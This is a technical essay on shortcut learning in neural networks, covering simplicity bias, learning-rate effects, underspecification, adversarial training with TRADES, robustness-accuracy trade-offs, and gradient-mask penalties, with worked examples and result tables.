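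Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a zero with a car and the other a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied only on the digit. Randomising the digits reduced accuracy to about chance, while randomising the photographs barely changed it. Shah and colleagues call this simplicity bias, and found that it can persist even when the simple feature predicts the label less well than a complex one. In that case, the bias also lowers accuracy on ordinary test data.

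A network might favour a feature for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). For example, a large object is more available than a small one. They generated data that varied the two independently, and compared what networks learned with what an ideal statistical classifier would do. Linear models stayed fairly close to the ideal. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a network rely too heavily on the more available feature, even when the other was more predictive.

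Text classifiers have similar biases. If the training examples consist of code in Spanish and prose in English, a small language model fine-tuned to tell the two classes apart will tend to sort new passages by language. When two features both separate the classes like this, a single strength score for each feature, much like a chess rating, predicts which one the model will use in most cases, including for pairs that weren't used to fit the scores. Conspicuous features such as language score near the top, while lying and sycophancy score near the bottom. But a prompt that names the intended feature often moves a fine-tuned model towards it, without any change in the loss.

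Networks seem to underuse the overall outline of objects in photographs. The most recent large comparison is a study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, which dpa-AFX's German wire report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes. The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to leave, for instance, only a black silhouette or only a patch of fur with no outline, then compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only clue.

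In a follow-up experiment, the team filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Models trained on both pictures and text behaved more like people overall, but they lost this advantage when an object's shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone.

A butterfly made of crosses is unlike anything in a normal training set, so failing to recognise one doesn't prove that a network ignores outlines in photographs, and "crossword puzzle" isn't an absurd answer. But experiments with other pictures suggest the same weakness. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared 50 people with over a thousand models on objects whose outlines had been broken into pieces. People stayed highly accurate even when the fragmentation was severe, while leading models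 often failed. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five strong networks on objects whose outer contour belonged to one category and whose texture belonged to another. The networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials when told to go by shape, and the texture in 56% when told to go by texture. The networks received no such instruction, so the tests weren't identical, but their two figures add up to 62%, which is less than the human score for shape alone.

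If networks neglect outlines, changing the objective may not fix the problem. Kayyam (2026), an employee of the chip company BrainChip, argues in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* that convolutional networks rely on texture because of their architecture, and that neither more data nor augmentation will change this. Burgert and colleagues' experiments with shuffled pictures are evidence against the strong version of this view, because a more modern training recipe made a network of the same design much less dependent on local shape. The experiments don't show that any recipe would bring networks up to human performance on outlines.

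### A race between a shortcut and a better rule

Part of the bias towards simple features comes from the training procedure. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for an artificial problem. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, takes many small steps, each adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on a batch of examples.

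In their problem, an input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these two numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a small fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The XOR rule is always right, so if predictive power alone determined what a model learns, the model would learn XOR rather than the shortcut.

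When exceptions to a shortcut are rare enough, a network can learn the shortcut instead of XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar show this for a network with one hidden layer, given about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions.

Early in training, the network's outputs are close to zero, and the shortcut gets a large gradient immediately because it predicts the label without help from any other input. The weights for XOR can also grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the shortcut gets a large head start. Later, the network uses the shortcut to answer most examples confidently, and their loss falls almost to zero. These examples then contribute very little gradient towards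 learning a better rule, and the examples where the shortcut fails are too few to compensate.

With more exceptions the outcome can change. In simulations with 100 inputs, networks did learn XOR when exceptions were common enough, and eventually got the exceptions right. They kept the shortcut as well, in a separate set of neurons. For an idealised network with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which XOR catches up. If $s_0$ is the initial strength of the XOR feature and $\gamma^*=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, it is

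$$\tau^*=\frac{\ln\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*},$$

where time means the number of steps multiplied by their size. With $s_0=0.01$, the formula gives about 13 when one example in ten is an exception, 59 when it is one in a hundred, and 404 when it is one in a thousand. A developer who stops training at time 50 would get a model dominated by XOR in the first case and by the shortcut in the other two, even though XOR is the more accurate rule in all three.

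The full proof shows that a network can rely on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one because of the order in which it learns them, so we can't predict from the loss alone which feature a network will rely on. The proof covers only a very simple network and extremely strong correlations, and it doesn't establish that learning order also decides what large networks learn from photographs.

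### What the optimiser's settings change

The first premise, that training selects for low loss, is true but incomplete. Many models can fit the same training data, and the optimiser's settings affect which one a developer gets.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with a higher learning rate, which means larger steps, did better on test data where a shortcut no longer predicted the label. In most experiments, they trained every network until it classified all of its training examples correctly, so no network had an advantage on the training labels. They used several datasets with planted shortcuts, including a ten-class version of the composites of digits and photographs, in which the digit was misleading for 10% of the training examples. The effect held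 for several architectures and for photographs of celebrities, where the team measured accuracy on the group that the network classified least accurately.

In their explanation, networks learn the shortcut early whatever the learning rate, but a high rate makes the outputs grow quickly, so the networks become more confident in the shortcut. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 975 out of 1,000 training images in a two-class problem. If a network follows it with 90% confidence, the 25 exceptions account for 36% of the total cross-entropy. At 99% confidence they account for 92%, and at 99.9% for more than 99%. The exceptions then dominate each update and push the network away from the shortcut. With a low learning rate this push is weaker, so a network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

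In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, the exceptions' share of the training loss, at its peak, correlated very strongly with test accuracy, as expected under this explanation. The correlation doesn't prove the mechanism, and they say they don't have a complete account. The learning rate can only be raised so far, because steps that are too large make training diverge. Still, large learning rates matched or beat the other settings they tried, including batch size, momentum and penalties on large weights, at combining robustness to shortcuts with greater reliance on core features and easier compression.

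Some settings make a model more robust without changing its features. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Crawford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% when an attacker could change pixel values by at most 1. But an attacker needed a change of the same average size to alter the network's features with SAM as without it (0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training). SAM seems to have removed many of the bugs without changing the brittle features.

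### Equal scores from different models

Even models trained with the same settings can behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The models in each set scored almost the same on held-out data. The researchers then ran stress tests, each designed to probe one particular requirement. For example, they tested image classifiers on photographs with added blur or noise, and classifiers of eye disease on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The models' scores differed more on these tests than on the held-out data.

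D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Held-out accuracy is then a poor basis for choosing among them. Underspecification also weakens the original argument, because if some of these models do well on a stress test, high accuracy doesn't require a model to depend on the patterns that fail there.

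Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial problem that many classifiers solve with perfect accuracy, and at least one of them is also perfectly robust. Standard losses lead to an accurate classifier that isn't robust, while adversarial training finds the robust one. The robust classifier is perfectly accurate too, but nothing in the standard objective favours it.

The argument therefore needs amending. Training for accuracy permits a model to rely on any feature that predicts the label, including brittle and irrelevant ones, and the learner's biases determine which ones it uses. Those biases come from the architecture, the optimiser's settings, the length of training and chance. This version is weaker than the original, since it doesn't predict that a model will use a particular bad feature just because the feature is there. But it is better supported and, unlike the original,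 it explains why networks ignore useful signals such as the vehicle under the digit.

A developer may sometimes be able to discourage a bad feature with a larger learning rate or a longer training run instead of a new objective. Penalising one bad feature may also lead the model to rely on the next easiest predictive feature to learn, which could be just as bad. Stress tests can reveal some of these substitutions before deployment, provided that someone has thought of the right test.

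## Penalising sensitivity to small changes and its cost in accuracy

A larger learning rate discourages bad features only indirectly. Adversarial training changes the objective itself, to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. For images, researchers most often let the attacker move every pixel value up or down by at most some limit $\varepsilon$. A common limit is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is about 0.031 if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

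Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the network fixed and searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, shifting the pixels slightly over perhaps ten rounds. The outer step then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on these adversarial examples, which keep their original labels. The inner search may miss the worst change, and it has to run again for every batch. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, estimate that this typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, though they mention faster methods.

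### Why brittle features lose their credit

In the two-hospital data, the simple loss from the previous section was $-(0.8\,w_{\text{mark}}+0.6\,w_{\text{lungs}})$, so weight on either feature lowered it. Now let an attacker repaint the corner of each scan. The mark's agreement with the label falls from 0.8 to −1, the lungs keep their 0.6, and for positive weights the loss becomes $w_{\text{mark}}-0.6\,w_{\text{lungs}}$. Any weight on the mark now raises the loss, so the best weight is zero. (A negative weight wouldn't help, because the attacker would simply repaint the mark the other way.)

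Often the effect is a matter of degree. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose features follow bell curves with opposite means. An ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance $s$. In a close approximation to the adversarial problem, training leaves the mean alone but replaces $s$ with

$$\frac{s}{2}+c+\sqrt{c\,s+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $c$ grows with the strength of the attack. Suppose feature A has mean 1 and variance 1, while feature B has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. B is the better predictor, right 98% of the time against 84% for A, but a much smaller change can reverse it. Ordinary training gives B 20 times the weight of A. With $c=0.1$, chosen here for illustration, the ratio falls to about 1.7.

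### TRADES and the price of a penalty

A network can fail under attack because it misclassifies the original picture, or because it classifies the original correctly but changes its answer after a small alteration. Zhang and colleagues call the rates of these failures the natural error and the boundary error, and the two add up to the total error under attack. Their method, TRADES, gives each a term of its own:

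$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for the original picture and $x'$ is an altered version within the limit. The first term is the ordinary loss. The penalty compares two predictions without using the label, so it also works on unlabelled pictures. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), implementations usually compute the difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

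A developer chooses the weight $\beta$ according to how much ordinary accuracy they are willing to give up. Zhang and colleagues tested different values of $\beta$ on CIFAR-10, with input changes of up to 0.031.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) by 18 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 5. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ordinary accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range.

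With a larger network and $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy without an attack and 56.6% under one, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for plain adversarial training. An ordinary network of the same design scored 95.3% on unaltered images. Ordinary networks classify almost no images correctly under this attack, so the TRADES network would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers altered more than about 15% of the inputs. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a mistake that an attacker chose may be much worse than a random one. Still, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reasonably expect that designers will be tempted to give up robustness if it lowers accuracy, since most street signs a self-driving car encounters will be ordinary.

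If $\beta$ is large enough, the best network may be one that always gives the same answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs between 0 and 1 whose labels alternate in stripes as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. The perfect classifier gets every unaltered input right, but its robust accuracy is zero because the attacker can push any input into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack.

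### An example where robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that is less contrived than those stripes and looks more like ordinary classification, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The weak features $x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta=3/\sqrt{d}$.

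When $d=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.03$, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at $0.03y$ but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

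Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so their average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and it is still right 95% of the time.

In a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, this attacker can lower the total for the correct label by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under adversarial training, a feature roughly has to agree with the label by more than $\varepsilon$, on average, to receive any weight. The strong feature agrees by 0.9, above the threshold of 0.06, but the weak ones agree by only 0.03. For one standard type of linear classifier, and with a slightly larger $\eta$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy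 but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% for both.

Their main theorem covers every possible classifier for this problem. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ (where $\delta$ is now an error rate instead of a change to the input), then against an attacker with $\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the bound on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

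The proof uses the fact that attacked weak features look exactly like natural ones from the opposite class. In 95% of attacked examples the strong feature is right, so it disagrees with the weak features. Such an example is indistinguishable from a natural example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it can be right about the attacked example only if it is wrong about the natural one. These natural examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with total error $\delta$ can be wrong on at most a fraction $\delta/0.05=20\delta$ of them. It is therefore right on at most the same fraction of the corresponding attacked examples, which limits its accuracy under attack to $0.95\times20\delta=19\delta$. Errors on the remaining natural examples add far less to accuracy under attack, so they can't raise the bound.

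This theorem holds however much training data is available, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that it may explain the accuracy losses they saw on real images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 92.2% accurate. Adversarial training against changes of up to 2, 4 and 8 (out of 255) reduced this to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. With the limit set at 8, adding unaltered images to the training raised ordinary accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

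### Whether real images leave room for both

The theorem depends on the strong feature's 5% error rate. If $x_1$ always equalled the label, a classifier that used it alone would be right on every example, and an attacker limited to 0.06 could not change its predictions. The artificial problem by Ilyas and colleagues is of this kind. Adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier there, because the classifier can ignore the brittle feature without losing accuracy.

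To find out which case real images resemble, Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest pair of training images with different labels.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
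| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy pictures. The distances from test pictures to training pictures of another class were slightly larger. In every dataset the gap between classes is more than twice the attack limit, so an attacker who stays within that limit can't turn two of these pictures from different classes into the same picture.

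Yang and colleagues then prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever classes are at least $2r$ apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than $r$, the picture is still within $r$ of a cat and more than $r$ from every other class, so the answer doesn't change. The proof doesn't apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues because the classes there overlap. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the other features follow bell curves, which extend over all values. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic.

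The measurements by Yang and colleagues show that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply directly to these datasets, but they are weaker evidence that training can produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They cover only pictures that have been collected. Yang and colleagues accept that the classes might come closer together in unlimited data, though they expect pictures that close to another class to be rare. The classifier in their proof also needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat. With only a finite sample, the nearest known picture may belong to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from brittle features and will lose that accuracy when they can't use those features.

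*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier isn't necessarily learnable from data just because it exists. Human vision is accurate and withstands small changes, so a robust classifier evidently exists for many tasks. The paper constructs a family of problems in which the sign of one input number always equals the label. For any of these problems, a learner can find a perfectly accurate linear classifier, and a perfectly robust classifier also exists. The robust classifier could be unlearnable if, for example, an attacker can flip the sign of that number and the robust rule is an arbitrary yes-or-no function of the other inputs. With 30 binary inputs there are over a billion combinations, and seeing the label for one doesn't help a learner predict the rest. Real photographs are surely more regular than that, so the construction doesn't establish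 how hard it is to learn a robust classifier for them.

### Data, dropout and network size

If the problem is learning from limited data, robust networks should do much better on their training pictures than on new ones. Yang and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training pictures correctly, but only 44% of its test pictures. Without an attack, its accuracy fell from 99.8% in training to 83.5% on the test, while the accuracy of a network with ordinary training fell from 100% to 93.8%.

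More labelled data helps both robust and ordinary networks. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy when examples are scarce, especially on MNIST, because the altered pictures act as extra training data. But as the training set grew, the ordinary networks overtook the robust ones in ordinary accuracy. They also cite Schmidt and colleagues, who studied a different artificial problem in which a robust classifier needs many more examples than an accurate one, but unlimited data would make a classifier both robust and accurate.

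Unlabelled pictures can also help reduce the loss of accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* sets out robust self-training, in which an accurate, ordinary network labels extra pictures. The robust network then learns to match both these labels and the original ones, so the accuracy term can include pictures it otherwise could not use.

Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. They tested it on house numbers with a version of robust self-training that used only labelled data. Ordinary accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2%, close to the 96.7% of an ordinary network with dropout, and robust accuracy rose from 51.4% to 55.2%. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10. With TRADES at $\beta=6$, it added nearly 4 points of robust accuracy but hardly changed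 ordinary accuracy. With plain adversarial training, it added 1.7 points of ordinary accuracy and slightly reduced robust accuracy.

Network size also affected how much accuracy was lost, at least on MNIST. With the same strong TRADES penalty, a smaller network scored 97.5%, compared with 99.2% under ordinary training. A larger network scored 99.6% with the penalty and 99.5% without it, and its robust accuracy was 98.7%. A small network may lack the capacity to fit both the pictures and all their altered versions. But MNIST is an easy dataset, so we can't conclude from this comparison that a larger network alone would prevent the loss on photographs.

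### The gap in recent experiments

CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 out of 255 is still a standard test. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.3 points in the 2026 experiments by Crawford and colleagues, compared with 12.6 points at the same attack limit in the 2018 experiments by Tsipras and colleagues. Accuracy under attack was also higher in 2026, at 61.6% compared with 41.9% in 2018. By the earlier calculation, the 2026 robust network makes fewer mistakes overall than an ordinary one once attackers alter about 9% of the inputs.

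These two experiments used different networks and attacks, so they give only a rough idea of progress, and neither is a record for the field. They also don't show what narrowed the gap. Larger networks, extra data and better protection against overfitting are plausible causes, given the older results, but testing them would require a controlled comparison that varies one at a time. Even the newer network misclassified more than a third of the pictures under attack, making it far less accurate than the classifier that Yang and colleagues proved possible.

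### Changes that the attacker did not make

A robust network has learned to withstand the changes in $\Delta$, but other changes may still cause errors. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial attacks, which were limited to small pixel changes. They then altered the test photographs in ways that neither network had trained on.

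| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Texture replaced, outlines kept | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Colours reversed | 32.4% | 23.3% |

The robust network did better when the texture was misleading, though both did badly, and it did considerably worse when the colours were reversed. Blurring the photographs left the ordinary network ahead by a similar margin throughout. A filter that removes fine detail but keeps strong edges eventually put the robust network in front. Itazuri and colleagues infer that adversarial training shifts a network towards larger shapes and away from fine texture, which helps only when the new change spares the shapes. (They also found that robust networks can be useful starting points for other image tasks.)

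With the wrong choice of $\Delta$, adversarial training can favour a spurious feature. Suppose the attacker in the two-hospital example can't repaint the corner but can make tiny changes to every pixel. The mark's agreement stays at 0.8, while the lungs' agreement falls to −0.2. The loss becomes $-0.8\,w_{\text{mark}}+0.2\,w_{\text{lungs}}$, and the best classifier uses only the mark. It would withstand every attack used in training but do no better than chance at Hospital C. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of changes depends on the application. Here the set would have to include repainting the corner, which a developer would think to add only after noticing the mark.

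## Penalising reliance on features named in advance

A developer who has noticed the hospital's mark could erase it from every scan, if it is easy to find and remove cleanly. The developer could instead leave the scans unchanged and add a term to the loss that grows when the model's answer depends on the mark.

### A loss with a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced an influential version of this idea. People supply a mask for a training example, which is a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the input, with ones wherever the input should not matter. The loss is

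$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. In the second term, $x_{nd}$ is one number in the input, such as a pixel value, and the derivative is the rate at which the log-probabilities change with it. The mask $A_{nd}$ multiplies this rate by 1 inside the forbidden region and by 0 elsewhere, so the term penalises only sensitivity to the forbidden pixels. The third term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

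Suppose a simple pneumonia classifier multiplies the mark by $w_{\text{mark}}$ and the appearance of the lungs by $w_{\text{lungs}}$, then converts the total into a probability $p$ with the logistic function. If the mask covers the mark, the second term for one scan is $\lambda_1(1-2p)^2\,w_{\text{mark}}^2$. For a confident prediction of $p=0.99$, that is about $0.96\,\lambda_1 w_{\text{mark}}^2$. A penalty on the slope of $p$ itself would be about 10,000 times smaller, because $p$ barely changes with the input when the model is confident. That may be why penalising the slope of the log probabilities worked best for Ross and colleagues.

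The method penalises sensitivity inside the mask instead of rewarding it elsewhere, because a good model can have small gradients even for relevant pixels when an example is far from the decision boundary. It uses a penalty rather than deleting the masked pixels because people draw masks imprecisely.

Their main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the original digits scored 55% on this test. When training used masks to penalise reliance on the squares, the network returned to its original accuracy.

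$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data. Here the held-out data contain the same misleading squares, so that method would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger $\lambda_1$ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

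### A model that is flat only at the training points

The penalty measures the slope only at the training examples. Let $m$ be 0 for Hospital B's mark and 1 for Hospital A's, and suppose the model's output depends on $m$ through $f(m)=3m^2-2m^3$. The slope, $6m(1-m)$, is zero at both values that occur in training, so the penalty is zero. Yet replacing Hospital B's mark with Hospital A's changes the output from 0 to 1.

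Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the steepest slope in a region around each example:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|.$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies it into the other quantity entry by entry, and $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\varepsilon$, which the mask confines to the forbidden part of the input. If the slope in the forbidden directions never exceeds $\delta$ in this region, then no allowed change can move the output by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. This follows from the mean value theorem. (The proof in the paper gives a looser bound and assumes that a function with a small slope must also have a slowly changing slope, which is false, but the tighter bound doesn't need that assumption.)

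The bound doesn't cover larger changes. If the mark is either 0 or 1 in training and the region extends only 0.1 either side of each value, the output can stay flat when the mark is near 0 or near 1 and still jump in between.

Finding the steepest slope exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations. The random version samples changes inside the mask and keeps the one that gives the steepest slope. The adversarial version searches step by step for a change that makes the slope steeper, much as adversarial training searches for one that changes the answer. Both can miss the steepest slope. The certified version uses interval arithmetic to follow the whole range of allowed inputs through the network, which gives an upper limit on the slope that is usually higher than the true maximum.

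The paper contains a discrepancy. Its formulas for the random and certified versions measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example, but the bound on reliance requires the gradient itself to be small, as in the objective above. If a model depended linearly on the mark, its gradient would not change, so the formulas would give zero however strongly the model relied on the mark.

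### Digits, skin lesions and leaves

Ghitu and colleagues compared these versions with ordinary training and with the earlier penalty, using Decoy MNIST, ISIC and Plant. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which about half of the benign cases show coloured patches. Plant is a set of microscope images of leaves, and networks trained on it tend to use the background. Each cell gives accuracy averaged over the groups, then worst-group accuracy.

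| Training | Decoy MNIST | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% / 22.4% | 82.0% / 51.7% | 70.8% / 52.5% |
| Penalty at training points | 92.2% / 85.4% | 72.5% / 63.0% | 74.5% / 64.8% |
| Region, random | 93.3% / 88.9% | 87.3% / 78.2% | 67.2% / 66.5% |
| Region, adversarial | 93.5% / 89.5% | 85.7% / 66.7% | 79.6% / 79.2% |
| Region, certified | 97.0% / 94.7% | 85.4% / 71.5% | 82.7% / 82.3% |

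The certified version improved worst-group accuracy by about 20 points on ISIC, 30 on Plant and 72 on Decoy MNIST, without lowering average accuracy. The other results on Plant are less reliable because the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between runs was 29 points for the random version and 21 for the penalty at training points, compared with 1 for the certified version.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the masked feature and kept the others. To check, Ghitu and colleagues calculated certified limits on how much the gradient can vary when the masked part of the input changes, and separately when the core part changes. Lower limits mean a more stable response.

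| Training | Decoy MNIST, masked / core | ISIC, masked / core | Plant, masked / core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 497 / 332 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 4,011 / 4,411 |
| Penalty at training points | 4.4 / 7.7 | 0.0017 / 0.002 | 4,520 / 4,657 |
| Region, certified | 0.9 / 39 | 0.90 / 1.07 | 89 / 98 |

On Decoy MNIST the certified version worked roughly as intended, cutting the masked figure by a factor of over 500 and the core figure by a factor of about 8. On Plant it cut both by a factor of about 45. This looks like general smoothing, so the accuracy gain there isn't clear evidence that the network learned to ignore the background in particular. On ISIC the older penalty made the network almost insensitive to everything, and average accuracy fell by more than 9 points. The certified version raised both figures on ISIC while improving worst-group accuracy, which suggests that these figures are a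 poor guide to accuracy on real photographs.

Weight decay complicates the comparison further. On Decoy MNIST, the older methods' performance depended heavily on weight decay and hardly at all on the share of training images with masks. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight decay was necessary for many earlier results, and perhaps their main cause. The certified version did well on this dataset without weight decay and collapsed only when no training images had masks. However, its accuracy dropped quickly when the network size changed, and Ghitu and colleagues report no certified results for their largest models.

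The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also covered core features, while masks that were too small had little effect.

### When suppressing a feature lowers the error

The case for penalising a spurious feature rests on the error split from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, which compares the prediction $h$ with $\bar h$, its average over the spurious feature. Writing $h-y$ as $(h-\bar h)+(\bar h-y)$ and squaring gives

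$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h-y)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)(\bar h-y)\big],$$

with all averages taken over deployment data. Now consider only cases with the same core features. If the spurious feature reveals nothing more about $y$, then $h-\bar h$ is unrelated to $y$ and averages to zero, so the last term disappears. That leaves the error of the averaged predictor and the variation that the spurious feature causes.

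For example, the best possible predictor for Hospitals A and B combines the mark with the lungs. Suppose Hospital C prints one of the same two marks on each scan at random, and half its patients have pneumonia. The predictor's squared error there is 0.296, of which 0.185 is the error of the averaged predictor and 0.111 comes from variation due to the mark. Eliminating the dependence on the mark would remove the 0.111. Training on the lungs alone would do slightly better, with an error of 0.160, because the averaged predictor doesn't make the best use of the lungs.

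At Hospitals A and B the mark does reveal more, so the condition fails and the last term in the equation is minus twice the average covariance between $h$ and $y$ among cases with the same core features. For this predictor, that term outweighs the variation term, and removing the dependence by averaging out the mark more than doubles the error, from 0.075 to 0.160.

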